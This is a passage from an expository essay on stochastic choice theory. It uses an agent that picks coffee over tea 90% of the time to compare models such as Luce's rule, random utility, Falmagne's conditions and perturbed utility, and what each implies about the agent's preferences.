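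The tremble model can't fit these numbers, since 90% and 80% imply different error rates. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model that in effect fixes this problem. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and on each occasion the agent draws a random level of excitation. If that level passes only one threshold, the agent takes that option. If it passes both, the agent picks at random, and if it passes neither, the agent draws again. The agent therefore picks at random more often when two options are close in value.

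| Model | Coffee over tea, 90% | Tea over water, 80% | Prediction for coffee over water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce (logit) | gap of 2.20 | gap of 1.39 | 97.3% |
| Thurstone, normal errors | gap of 1.81 | gap of 1.19 | 98.3% |
| Dawkins | random pick on 20% of occasions | random pick on 40% of occasions | 96% |

An observer would need to see a great many choices to distinguish these predictions. According to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's data on pairs very well. Someone who only wants to know which drink the agent prefers doesn't need to distinguish the models, because in all three the agent chooses the preferred drink more than half the time.

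Luce's rule runs into a practical difficulty when the agent never takes one option over another. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who usually takes wine over beer and sometimes takes soda over beer, but never takes soda over wine. Luce's rule would have to give soda a weight of zero, and then Alice could never take it over beer either. In the simplest version of the paper's solution, the agent never takes an option if another on the menu has more than a certain multiple of its weight. If coffee, tea and water have weights of 36, 4 and 1 and the multiple is 20, the agent always takes coffee over water but still mixes between the other pairs. As with Luce's sweetened cups, only large differences give perfectly consistent choices.

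### When the same gap gives different percentages

All three models in the table imply strong stochastic transitivity, and people often violate it. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), who showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area but different in shape. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other one had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it didn't. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong stochastic transitivity would require them to pick the larger one at least 85% of the time in both comparisons.

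The difference in area was the same both times, but it was easier to see when the shapes were alike. The majority chose correctly in both cases, but the size of the majority was a poor guide to the size of the difference. Female túngara frogs show a similar pattern when choosing between recorded mating calls. They chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%, which violates strong transitivity but satisfies moderate transitivity.

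Savage gives an example that works like the biscuit test. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. When the child is offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, the child immediately prefers it to the first but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain bicycle.

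He and Natenzon study a model, proposed by Halff in 1976, that allows for such cases:

P(x, {x, y}) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here d measures how different the two options are, and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. Similar options are easier to compare, so a small gap in value produces a lopsided split, while the agent may still mix between very different options even when the gap is large. He and Natenzon prove that choices from pairs fit this model exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity.

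The ratio inside the brackets is one measure of "strength of preference", but it combines how much better an option is with how easy the options are to compare. Coffee and tea are fairly different drinks, so a 90/10 split between them suggests a larger gap in value than a 90/10 split between two brands of coffee would. The model also helps with another weakness of the basic Fechner model, which predicts that people will choose dominated lotteries far more often than they usually do. Because a dominated lottery is easy to compare with the one that dominates it, the model predicts that people will rarely choose it by mistake.

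This complicates the sweetening test from the previous section. An agent that keeps mixing after the host adds a biscuit may have a complete ranking but find coffee hard to compare with tea. Under the model, the biscuit should shift the split at least slightly, whereas an agent with a preferential gap might keep the same split. But no one could detect a small enough shift with a realistic number of cups.

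### Trying the worse drink on purpose

The teas needn't be mistakes. An agent may know that it likes coffee best and occasionally give tea a try. Ok and Tserenjigmid call a stochastic choice function "compatible with experimentation" if some complete and transitive ranking meets three conditions:

- The option that the agent takes most often from any menu is among the best on that menu.
- If one option ranks above another, the agent never takes the lower one more often than the higher one from a menu that has both.
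- If the agent takes one option more often than another from every menu that has both, ignoring menus from which it takes neither, that option ranks strictly higher.

If coffee and tea are the only drinks, an agent that takes coffee 90% of the time counts as preferring coffee. With more drinks, the observer also has to look at choices from other menus. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the more frequent choice can be treated as the preferred one if the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and removing options from a menu doesn't change how the remaining ones rank by frequency.

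Suppose an agent ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice. From any menu, it takes the best drink 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. It therefore sometimes takes juice when the only other drink is coffee or the only other drink is tea, but never when both are available. An agent that mixed only because it lacked a strict preference couldn't behave this way, because if it found juice acceptable against each of the other drinks, it should also find juice acceptable against both. The pattern makes sense if the agent is trying out its second choice.

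Many agents pass both this test and the test for indifference, including one that follows Luce's rule with weights of 36 for coffee, 4 for tea and 1 for water. If we explain its choices by indifference, all three drinks are tied, but if we explain them by experimentation, coffee ranks above tea and tea above water. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so the observer has to decide between the rankings on other grounds.

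Meeting the test's conditions also doesn't establish what its name suggests, because an agent that chooses tea only by accident can meet them too. An agent that is experimenting presumably hopes to learn something, but in the coffee case its information stays fixed. *Deliberately Stochastic* points out that people's choices vary even in experiments that give them no feedback, where trying something out has no value, so curiosity can explain only some of the variation.

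### The tray with two coffees

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963), in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, imagine someone who takes tea more often than coffee, and they say that this person prefers tea. The person then sees a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. Luce's rule implies that the person may now take coffee more often than tea, but Becker and colleagues didn't believe this would happen.

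Suppose a person chooses tea over a single coffee 60% of the time. Under Luce's rule, we can give tea a weight of 6 and coffee a weight of 4. If we add a second, identical coffee, it also has a weight of 4, so the chance that the person chooses a coffee rises to 8/14, or 4/7. Coffee is now the more frequent choice, although neither drink has changed. Thurstone's model with independent normal errors gives nearly the same result, about 56%, because each cup of coffee gets its own error and so its own chance of seeming unusually good. Reversing the majority in the 90/10 case takes more cups, but with one coffee and ten teas, Luce's rule predicts that the agent will choose tea 53% of the time.

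If the person instead treats the identical cups as one option, as most people surely would, a different problem arises. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) illustrates it with buses and a train. A traveller choosing between the train and any one bus takes the bus 60% of the time. When three buses that differ only in colour are available alongside the train, the traveller still takes a bus 60% of the time, so each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the train 40%. The train is now the most frequent choice, even though the traveller usually takes any one bus over it when those are the only two options. On Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition, the train would be tied with every bus, because each of them is the most frequent choice from some menu.

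Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Becker and colleagues designed an experiment to test it. They used wagers instead of drinks, and some of the wagers were very similar to each other. Empirical studies have documented systematic violations of Luce's rule, and Gul and colleagues write that Debreu anticipated the best known of them.

Gul and colleagues keep Luce's idea but apply it to attributes. The traveller first chooses between "bus" and "train", with weights of 3 and 2, and then picks a vehicle of that kind, so the number of buses no longer affects the chance of taking the train. An observer can work out which options share an attribute from the choices themselves, because two options count as duplicates when swapping one for the other leaves the chances of choosing everything else unchanged.

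Yellott's example suggests why Luce's rule seemed natural. If a host offers coffee, tea and milk, and then replaces each drink with the same number of identical copies, the chance of ending up with coffee should presumably stay the same. In Thurstone's framework, only double exponential errors guarantee this, and they lead to Luce's rule. But if the host copies only the coffee, Luce's rule implausibly predicts that the guest is more likely to end up with coffee.

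This doesn't undermine the inference from 90/10 when there is just one cup of each. But "the agent prefers what it takes most often" is a safe rule only for pairs, because on larger menus the answer can depend on whether we count cups or kinds of drink.

### Errors that favour one drink

Even for pairs, the inference assumes that errors are impartial. In the models above, the noise is as likely to help tea as coffee. Suppose instead that it favours coffee by an average amount b. Under the logit form, a 90% share of coffee then implies

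u(coffee) − u(tea) + b = 2.20.

The split determines only the sum of b and the difference in value, coffee's minus tea's. If b is 3, tea is worth 0.8 more than coffee, so the agent prefers tea even though it chooses tea only one time in ten.

Lapses can mislead in the same way. An agent might prefer tea but be half asleep on 90 mornings in 100, when it takes the nearest cup. The host always puts the coffee nearest. On the other ten mornings the agent looks at what is on offer and takes tea. It ends up with coffee 90 times in 100, even though it takes tea whenever it chooses deliberately.

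The host can again reveal this habit by swapping the cups. If tea is nearer half the time, the agent will take 45 coffees and 55 teas out of 100. Fechner had the same problem with weights. The order in which people lifted them affected their judgement, so he had to balance the order across trials. Balancing should average out any bias from the set-up.

A defender can also point out that if someone who prefers tea chooses coffee 90% of the time, their bias toward coffee must exceed 2.20 on the logit scale. If they choose coffee 99% of the time, the bias must exceed 4.60. A slight tendency to reach for coffee could outweigh their preference this often only if there were very little other noise.

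Swapping the cups won't reveal a habit of saying "coffee" before thinking, but the host could wait until the agent is wide awake, or give it more reason to care which drink it gets. Tea should then become rarer if the tea choices were errors, and more common if the coffee choices were.

Improving the tea helps distinguish a habit from a preference if the habit works like a lapse. An agent that says "coffee" without thinking on 85% of occasions will keep taking coffee at least 85% of the time, however many biscuits come with the tea, whereas an agent with a real but limited preference for coffee will eventually switch. But a habit could also act as a constant bonus for coffee, which enough biscuits can outweigh. If this kind of habit also persists when the agent pays full attention, the agent will choose exactly as one that prefers coffee would, and an observer who still believes it prefers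 tea will need evidence other than its choices.

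## The view that the preference itself changes from one occasion to the next

Tastes vary from day to day, and on this view the agent wanted tea the ten times it chose it. This reading is simpler than the previous two, which give the agent one fixed attitude to coffee and tea and then explain part of its behaviour by something else, such as a habit, a slip or curiosity. Someone who takes tea on a morning when tea appeals to them more hasn't made a mistake, and they would be surprised to hear that they had no preference.

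On this view, the agent always chooses the drink it ranks higher at that moment. The ten teas therefore show that it sometimes strictly preferred tea, not that it lacked a strict preference. A 90/10 split means that the agent ranks coffee above tea on 90% of occasions and below it on the other 10%.

Changing rankings can also explain a pattern that the previous section put down to some options being hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment by Clithero in which people chose between snacks. They took KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If each snack had one fixed value and all comparisons were equally easy, the last figure should have been above 84%. But suppose the rankings, from best to worst, occur in these proportions:

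- KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks: 58%
- Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's: 23%
- Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat: 16%
- KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's: 3%

These add up to exactly the observed choices without anyone finding a comparison difficult. Si tested both explanations on this experiment and on one about judging images, and found that differences in ranking explained the choices better than difficult comparisons did in both. The data pool many people, so they mainly show that people differ, but the same arithmetic would work for one person who wants chocolate on some days and fruit on others.

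### The random utility model

The standard formal version of this view is the random utility model, which Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied in the paper that began the literature. On each occasion the agent draws a complete ranking of all the options, without ties, and takes whichever available option ranks highest. If μ(≻) is the probability of drawing the ranking ≻, then

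P(x, S) = the sum of μ(≻) over all rankings in which x is the best option in S.

The name "random utility" comes from a version in which the agent draws a utility for each option instead of drawing a ranking of the options. *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) shows that the two versions allow the same choice probabilities, because only the order of the utilities affects the choice and ties have probability zero.

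The probabilities μ must not depend on the menu. What the host puts on the tray doesn't influence the agent's mood. If the smell of coffee could create a craving for coffee, the agent's preference would still change between occasions, but the model would no longer apply. Without this restriction the view would be empty, because we could explain any choices by supposing that the probabilities change with the menu.

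Thurstone's model, from the previous section, also meets this definition. Each draw of the random errors puts the options in some order, and the agent takes the highest. Luce's rule fits too, as does the tremble model, because an agent that picks at random on 20% of occasions chooses like one that draws a random ranking on those occasions. Someone who thinks the tea choices are errors and someone who thinks they reflect a change of preference can therefore agree on every choice probability for every menu, while disagreeing about whether the randomness is part of the agent's preference or interferes with it.

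### What a third drink can show

Any split between two drinks fits the model. If the agent takes coffee with probability p, we can say that it ranks coffee above tea with probability p. Choices between coffee and tea alone therefore can't test the view, and the host has to offer other menus to test it.

Suppose the host adds a cup of stale coffee. The agent never takes it, but now takes fresh coffee 95% of the time instead of 90%, and tea 5% instead of 10%. Perhaps the stale coffee makes the fresh coffee look good by comparison. An agent that draws its rankings from a fixed distribution can't behave this way, because tea would still rank above fresh coffee on 10% of occasions, and the agent wouldn't take fresh coffee on any of them.

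This reasoning applies to any option. If x is the best option on a large menu, it is also the best on any smaller menu that contains it. The model therefore implies regularity:

P(x, S) ≥ P(x, T) whenever S contains x and T contains everything in S.

Regularity rules out the effect of the stale coffee, but the model still allows the behaviour that seemed to show a preferential gap, where an agent mixes between tea and either coffee but always takes coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee. The agent might rank tea above both coffees half the time and below both the other half, while always ranking the coffee with a biscuit above the plain one. Each of these rankings is complete. The biscuit improves the coffee, but never enough to move it above tea when the agent ranks tea higher. Sweetening one option can therefore show that two options aren't tied, but not that the agent is unable to rank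 them.

### Working out the rankings from the choices

With three drinks, an observer can recover the whole distribution of rankings. Suppose the agent's rankings occur in these proportions:

| Ranking, best first | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice | 60% |
| juice, coffee, tea | 20% |
| coffee, juice, tea | 10% |
| tea, coffee, juice | 10% |

The agent then takes coffee over tea 90% of the time, coffee over juice 80% of the time and tea over juice 70% of the time. When all three are available, it takes coffee 70% of the time, juice 20% and tea 10%.

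The observer sees only these choices and wants to know how often the agent holds the ranking coffee, tea, juice. Tea ranks above juice on 70% of occasions. On some of those, tea also ranks above coffee, and these are the occasions on which the agent takes tea from the full menu, which is 10%. On the remaining 60%, coffee ranks above tea and tea above juice. In symbols,

P(tea, {tea, juice}) − P(tea, {coffee, tea, juice}) = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

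This difference is a simple case of a Block–Marschak polynomial. The general formula is

K(x, S) = the sum of (−1)^n × P(x, T) over every menu T that contains S,

where n is the number of options that T has in addition to those in S.

Saito gives a proof by Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik that generalises the calculation for tea. On any occasion when x is the best option in S, some of the options outside S rank above x and the others rank below it. P(x, S) is the sum of the probabilities of all these cases. The alternating signs cancel every case except the one in which all the outside options rank above x. So K(x, S) is the probability that x ranks above everything else in S and below everything outside S.

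Under the random utility model, the polynomials are probabilities, so none of them can be negative. With the stale coffee, the polynomial for fresh coffee on the menu of fresh coffee and tea would have to be the probability that the agent ranks stale coffee first, fresh coffee second and tea last, but it equals 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05.

In 1978, the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. If none of the polynomials is negative, some distribution of rankings produces the agent's choice probabilities. Barberá and Pattanaik proved the same result in 1986 without knowing about Falmagne's work.

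Falmagne's condition is equivalent to regularity with three drinks but stricter with four. Suppose the agent takes coffee 90% of the time when the alternative is tea. Adding either juice or water lowers coffee's share to 85%, and adding both lowers it to 70%. Coffee's share never rises as the menu grows, so regularity holds. But the polynomial is 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.70 = −0.10, so Falmagne's condition fails. Juice and water each displace coffee on 5% of occasions when added alone, so together they can displace it on at most 10%, and coffee should keep a share of at least 80%.

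### A test for whatever menus the host has offered

The observer needs choice probabilities from every menu to calculate all the polynomials, and ten drinks make 1,013 menus of two or more. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that applies to any collection of menus, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, which they published around 1990.

As Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, presents it, the axiom concerns lists of "trials". A trial consists of a menu S and some part A of that menu, and it succeeds if the agent's choice from S is in A. For any finite list of trials, with repeats allowed, the axiom requires that

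the sum of the probabilities of success ≤ the largest number of trials in the list that could succeed under a single ranking.

An agent could choose coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee in three separate trials. No single ranking is consistent with all three choices, but some are consistent with two. The probabilities of the three choices can therefore add up to at most 2.

In an example from Si, put here in terms of coffee, tea and water, an agent takes coffee over tea 90% of the time, tea over water 90% of the time, and coffee over water only 60% of the time. It therefore takes water over coffee 40% of the time, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. No distribution of rankings can produce these choices, because coffee would rank below tea on 10% of occasions and tea below water on 10%, so coffee could rank below water on at most 20%. An agent that always ranks coffee above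 tea and tea above water, but finds coffee and water especially hard to compare, could still choose this way. Finding this pattern in one agent would therefore be evidence for a fixed preference with errors and against a changing one.

Stoye proves in one paragraph that the axiom is necessary and sufficient. An agent with a single fixed ranking has a list of choice probabilities that are all 0 or 1, and an agent whose ranking varies has a weighted average of such lists. The random utility model therefore allows exactly these weighted averages, and any other set of choice probabilities violates the axiom for some sequence of trials.

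### How people do on these tests

*Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) applied Falmagne's conditions to individuals. Each of 141 participants made 156 choices, six from every possible menu of two or more lotteries drawn from a set of five. The study compared the random utility model with an alternative that allowed any choice probabilities. It found strong evidence that a large majority of participants satisfied the model, and strong evidence against the model for four people.

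These results are stronger evidence for the model than for the claim that preferences change. A participant with fixed values and Thurstone's random errors would also have passed. Six choices per menu is a small number, since someone who takes one option 90% of the time has about a 53% chance of taking it all six times. The experiment's strength is that it covered every menu.

Long menus may be a bigger problem for this view. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, used the theorems about random utility to test for choice overload, in which a larger menu leaves the chooser worse off, and found strong evidence of it. For example, someone overwhelmed by a long menu might fall back on a familiar option. Its share would then rise as the host added others, which would violate regularity.

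The students who took a clearly worse lottery 4% or 5% of the time are also a problem for the view that every choice reflects the agent's ranking at the time. It is hard to believe that they wanted less money on one occasion in twenty, so some variation in choice must come from errors. If errors are that common when one option is better in every respect, they could also account for some of the ten teas.

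### Majorities that go round in a circle

If rankings do vary, an observer might still hope to sum them up by majority, so that "the agent prefers coffee to tea" means that coffee ranks higher on most occasions. The difficulty is one that the Marquis de Condorcet found in voting in 1785. Suppose the agent holds each of these rankings a third of the time:

- coffee, tea, juice
- tea, juice, coffee
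- juice, coffee, tea

Coffee is above tea in two of the three rankings, tea above juice in two, and juice above coffee in two, so the agent makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. It has a consistent ranking on each occasion, but its majority choices form a loop.

If an agent's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, the three probabilities in a loop of three can add up to at most 2, so they cannot all be higher than two-thirds. A loop with 90% at each step would therefore rule this view out. An indifferent agent with odd habits could produce such a loop, as an earlier section noted.

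With ten drinks, however, 90% is possible. If the drinks are numbered from 1 to 10, with coffee as 1 and tea as 2, the agent could have ten rankings, each held 10% of the time. Each ranking starts with a different drink and continues in numerical order, going back to 1 after 10. Coffee then ranks above tea in every ranking except the one that starts with tea, so the agent takes coffee over tea 90% of the time. It also takes tea over drink 3, drink 3 over drink 4, and so on up to drink 10 over coffee, each 90% of the time.

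This agent produces the same 90/10 split between coffee and tea as an agent that nearly always likes coffee best. But it chooses coffee over drink 6 only half the time, and when all ten drinks are available it chooses each 10% of the time, so coffee is its favourite no more often than tea is.

MacIver (2017), writing about elections, points out that the same construction with N options gives majorities of 1 − 1/N. A hundred drinks could form a loop in which the agent takes each over the next 99% of the time. So requiring a larger majority before we say the agent "prefers" one drink to another doesn't guarantee that its preferences form a ranking.

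Loops with majorities this large require a very particular mix of rankings. MacIver cites a bound by Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès for the case where the distribution of rankings is picked at random, with all distributions equally likely. For four drinks and majorities of 70%, the chance of a loop is below one in 2,000 by this bound. Real moods don't arise that way, but the figure suggests that an observer who finds a large majority for coffee over tea needn't expect a loop.

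Single choices, like majorities, can form a loop. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider someone who compares three options in pairs and draws a new ranking for each comparison. The chance that the three choices form a loop is never more than 1/3. It reaches 1/3 with the three rankings above, where the choices go round in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27, so even this agent will look consistent two times out of three. Rubinstein and Segal conclude from this and similar procedures that a low number of loops doesn't prove that people have a fixed ranking and occasionally make mistakes.

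### Different rankings behind the same choices

With three drinks, the observer could work out how often the agent held each ranking, but with four or more this is usually impossible. The table shows two agents that choose among coffee, tea, juice and water.

| Ranking, best first | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice, water | 90% | 80% |
| tea, coffee, water, juice | 10% | never |
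| coffee, tea, water, juice | never | 10% |
| tea, coffee, juice, water | never | 10% |

Agents A and B both choose coffee over tea 90% of the time and juice over water 90% of the time, and neither takes a cold drink if a hot one is available. On the days when Agent A prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers water to juice. Agent B sometimes has each of these preferences, but never both on the same day. The two agents' choice probabilities are the same for every menu, so an observer could not tell them apart from any number of ordinary offers.

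The example adapts one that Peter Fishburn published in 1998. In his version, one agent holds each of the first two rankings half the time, and the other holds each of the last two half the time. Their choice frequencies are identical, even though they have no ranking in common. The general problem, according to Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2022), is that choices reveal how often one option ranks above a second, and how often a third ranks above a fourth, but not necessarily how often both are true at once.

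Turansick also shows that more than one distribution of rankings fits the data if, and only if, two of the agent's rankings put the same options in the top group but order the options differently both within that group and below it. Agent A's two rankings both put coffee and tea above juice and water, but they order each pair differently. Under Luce's rule every ranking has some probability, so with four or more options several distributions always fit the data.

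Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, work out how large the uncertainty can be. They imagine voters who rank four transport policies in Fishburn's four ways, with shares of 1/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8. The 3/8 group is suburban commuters, who prefer trains to buses and dislike paying to drive. An analyst with perfect data on the votes for every possible menu of policies could conclude only that suburban commuters make up between 1/4 and 5/8 of the population.

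The range comes from swaps like the one that turns part of Agent A into Agent B. Each swap takes an equal share of two rankings that have the same top group and exchanges their lower parts, which leaves the agent's choice probabilities unchanged. Caradonna and Turansick prove that two distributions over rankings produce the same choice probabilities for every menu if and only if a series of such swaps turns one into the other.

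Researchers can get a unique answer by assuming more about the rankings. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 2006 result by Gul and Pesendorfer that applies when the options are lotteries and every ranking follows expected utility. Under expected utility, the agent values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Lotteries help because one choice can depend on several comparisons. An agent choosing between an even chance of coffee or water and an even chance of tea or juice has to consider all four drinks. Another approach, which Turansick attributes to Honda, assumes that the agent has one true ranking and that cravings change the position of only one option at a time. This assumption would exclude Agent A, which changes its mind about two pairs of drinks on the same day.

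The host could also collect better data. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that the distribution is always recoverable if we can observe what the agent would choose from several menus on the same occasion, though it calls it far-fetched to expect such data for all menus. For our two agents, it would be enough to ask each morning for a choice between coffee and tea and another between juice and water, and then serve one of the two chosen drinks at random. Agent A would choose water exactly when it chose tea, and Agent B would never choose both tea and water.

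Asking twice also helps to test whether the agent really has moods. Suppose the host asks about coffee and tea twice in a row. If the answers reflect a mood that lasts through both questions, they should always match. If each answer contains its own independent error, they should match about 82% of the time. But matching answers wouldn't settle the issue, because a person who is half asleep all morning can make the same mistake twice. If the answers often differ, a defender of this view has to say that the agent's preference changed within a few seconds, which is hard to distinguish from a mistake.

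### Does this agent prefer coffee?

An agent with changing rankings has a preference on every occasion. One could argue that its preferences don't really change. If the agent takes tea exactly when it has slept badly, perhaps it has always preferred tea when tired and coffee when rested, and only its sleep varies. Under either description, the agent does not prefer coffee to tea without qualification, and the host who asks which it prefers should expect to hear that it depends on the day.

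*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) argues that a population can fit the random utility model while each person is rational in the ordinary sense, but that the same mix of rankings in a single agent may not look rational at all. The paper makes this precise with the threshold rule from the section on indifference, which counts an option as choosable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most likely option. An agent is fully rational by this measure if, for every λ, some ranking explains which options are choosable, even if that ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked.

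Suppose an agent ranks coffee above green tea and green tea above camomile 90% of the time, and reverses the whole ranking 10% of the time. It never chooses green tea when all three are available, but it chooses green tea over coffee 10% of the time and over camomile 90% of the time. If λ is 1/9 or less, green tea is choosable from both pairs but not from the full menu, which no single ranking can explain. If the agent reverses its ranking half the time, it fails the test for every λ and gets the lowest possible score.

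That seems too harsh. An agent that wants as much caffeine as possible when it is tired, and as little as possible when it is anxious, has a good reason never to pick the drink in the middle. The score measures how far one ranking could explain the choices, and this agent has more than one. The low score is a good reason not to attribute a single ranking to the agent, but it does little to show that the agent is confused.

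The difference matters most for the agent's welfare. If the ten teas were errors, the host would help the agent by leaving tea off the tray. If they reflect what the agent wanted at the time, removing tea makes the agent worse off on ten mornings in 100 and never makes it better off, just as it would make ten tea drinkers in a crowd of 100 worse off.

If the host can stock only one drink, coffee is the better choice when every morning matters equally. But the agent's ranking on a given morning shows only which drink it wants more, not how much more. Perhaps the agent only mildly favours coffee on ordinary days and badly needs tea when it has an upset stomach. If having the right drink matters more than nine times as much on a tea morning as on a coffee morning, the host should stock tea.

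Not knowing how the rankings fit together can matter too. Suppose the host serves coffee at breakfast and juice at lunch every day. Over 100 days, Agent A gets two unwanted drinks on each of 10 days, while Agent B gets one on each of 20 days. If two disappointments in one day are more than twice as bad as one, Agent A is worse off, but the host could not tell from an agent's ordinary choices whether it was A or B.

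The host could learn more by asking the agent the night before whether to leave tea off the next morning's tray, since two agents that both take coffee 90% of the time may answer differently. An agent that knows its tastes vary has a reason to keep both drinks available, and might even give up a biscuit to do so. An agent that always prefers coffee, and knows it sometimes grabs the wrong cup, should want the tea left off. The question only separates the two if they know why their choices vary, because an agent that mistakes its slips for changes in taste will also ask for the tea.

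## The view that the agent wants the mixture, and the experiments that test it

An agent whose tastes never change might also want the host to keep offering tea, because it might prefer a 90% chance of coffee and a 10% chance of tea to being sure of either drink. The host offers only the two cups, but the agent could create this gamble itself by putting ten slips of paper in a bag, marking one, and taking the tea whenever it draws the marked slip. Over 100 offers it would get about 90 coffees and 10 teas, and every choice would follow from what it wanted.

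Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed this kind of explanation. On this view, the observer has described the options wrongly, because the agent is choosing among lotteries over drinks. The agent has a fixed ranking of these lotteries and chooses the same one every time, so its drink varies only because the result of the draw varies.

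Some people prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. *Deliberately Stochastic* mentions an experiment by Kircher and colleagues in which people could keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, give both of them €5, or choose a lottery between those two outcomes. About a third chose the lottery, perhaps because it gave the other person a fair chance without ruling out the €7.50.

Expected utility doesn't allow this preference. If the agent prefers coffee, every slip it marks for tea lowers the lottery's average value, so it should mark none. An agent that wants the mixture must value some lotteries more than any of their prizes. Machina suggested that agents with convex preferences, who like to mix options they rank as equal, may value lotteries this way.

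When the agent draws the marked slip, it can still take the coffee. If it prefers coffee to tea, it seems to have good reason to put the slip back and draw again. But an agent that always redraws will always drink coffee and never get the mixture it wanted, so it has to treat the draw as binding. This makes sense when the lottery is meant to be fair, since someone who loses a fair coin toss isn't owed another. It is harder to see why an agent choosing only for itself would stick to the result.

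### A bonus for mixing

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent that gains something from spreading its choices. From each menu, it picks the choice probabilities that maximise its expected value plus a bonus that depends only on those probabilities. The most common bonus is proportional to entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If p is the probability of coffee, the agent maximises

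p × u(coffee) + (1 − p) × u(tea) − η[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where η is a positive number that sets how much the agent values mixing. The bonus is zero if the agent is certain to take one of the drinks, and it is largest if the agent takes each half the time.

At the best value of p, the derivative is zero, which gives

u(coffee) − u(tea) = η ln(p / (1 − p)).

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(coffee) − u(tea))/η).

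This is the logit formula. With η equal to 1, a 90% share of coffee implies a value gap of 2.20, as before. On larger menus, the same steps give each option a probability proportional to e^(u/η), which is Luce's rule.

If we set the value of tea at zero, coffee for certain is worth 2.197 to this agent. The 90/10 mixture gives it an average of 1.978 from the drinks and a bonus of 0.325 for mixing, or 2.303 in total, so it prefers the mixture. An agent with double exponential errors gets nothing from mixing and would always take coffee if it could avoid mistakes. The two agents have the same choice probabilities on every menu, so the host could not tell which one it was serving from any number of ordinary offers.

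Fudenberg and colleagues give several interpretations of their own formula. In one, the agent accepts some errors because avoiding them isn't worth the effort. On this reading the agent doesn't want to mix, and its tea choices are again mistakes.

In another, the agent is unsure how much it will like each drink. It plans as if an opponent will adjust the value of each drink to minimize the agent's average result, although the opponent incurs a penalty for setting these adjustments low. The opponent gives smaller bonuses to drinks that the agent relies on and larger ones to drinks that it neglects. In the version that produces the logit formula with η equal to 1, the adjustment is −ln p, which adds 0.105 to coffee and 2.303 to tea. Both drinks then total about 2.30 (2.197 + 0.105 for coffee and 0 + 2.303 for tea). Because they are equally good in this worst case, the agent has no reason to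 change its 90/10 split. Fudenberg and colleagues note that one can also read this as a wish to avoid regret about the drink not taken.

Other bonuses lead to choices that differ slightly from those of any agent with changing rankings. In one example from the paper, the bonus is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose coffee has a value of 3, tea and juice 0, and water −1. The agent takes water 19.1% of the time when the only alternative is coffee, 17.7% when the host adds either tea or juice, and 16.1% when the host adds both. Falmagne's condition from the last section fails, because 0.191 − 0.177 − 0.177 + 0.161 is −0.002. The host would have to serve hundreds of thousands of cups to detect a difference this small.

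This agent takes the higher-value drink more often, whatever the bonus. If it takes coffee 90% of the time, it would also choose coffee when forced to commit to one drink.

### Hedging between two opinions

*Deliberately Stochastic* starts from the more general idea that the agent ranks lotteries and picks the best one it can make from the menu. The agent cares only about the final chance of each outcome and gets no pleasure from the draw itself.

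In a special case called cautious stochastic choice, the agent has several utility functions and doesn't know which to trust. For each one, it finds the sure sum of money that would be as good as a given lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

The paper's lotteries pay money, but a simplified version can use drinks. Suppose the agent can't decide whether it needs to wake up or calm down. The table gives the value of each option in each case, with every gamble valued at its average.

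| Option | If it needs to wake up | If it needs to calm down | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 30p | 26p | 26p |
| Tea for certain | 10p | 46p | 10p |
| 90% coffee, 10% tea | 28p | 28p | 28p |

The agent prefers the mixture to coffee and coffee to tea. A higher chance of coffee would make the mixture worse if the agent needs to calm down, and a lower chance would make it worse if the agent needs to wake up, so 90% is best.

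Adding a biscuit to either drink doesn't reveal what the cautious agent is doing, because if the biscuit is worth 2p on both assumptions, the best mixture is still exactly 90/10. An agent with a preferential gap could behave the same way. The two are closely related, since both have conflicting standards that they can't reduce to one, but the cautious agent has a rule for settling the conflict, which gives it a complete ranking of lotteries.

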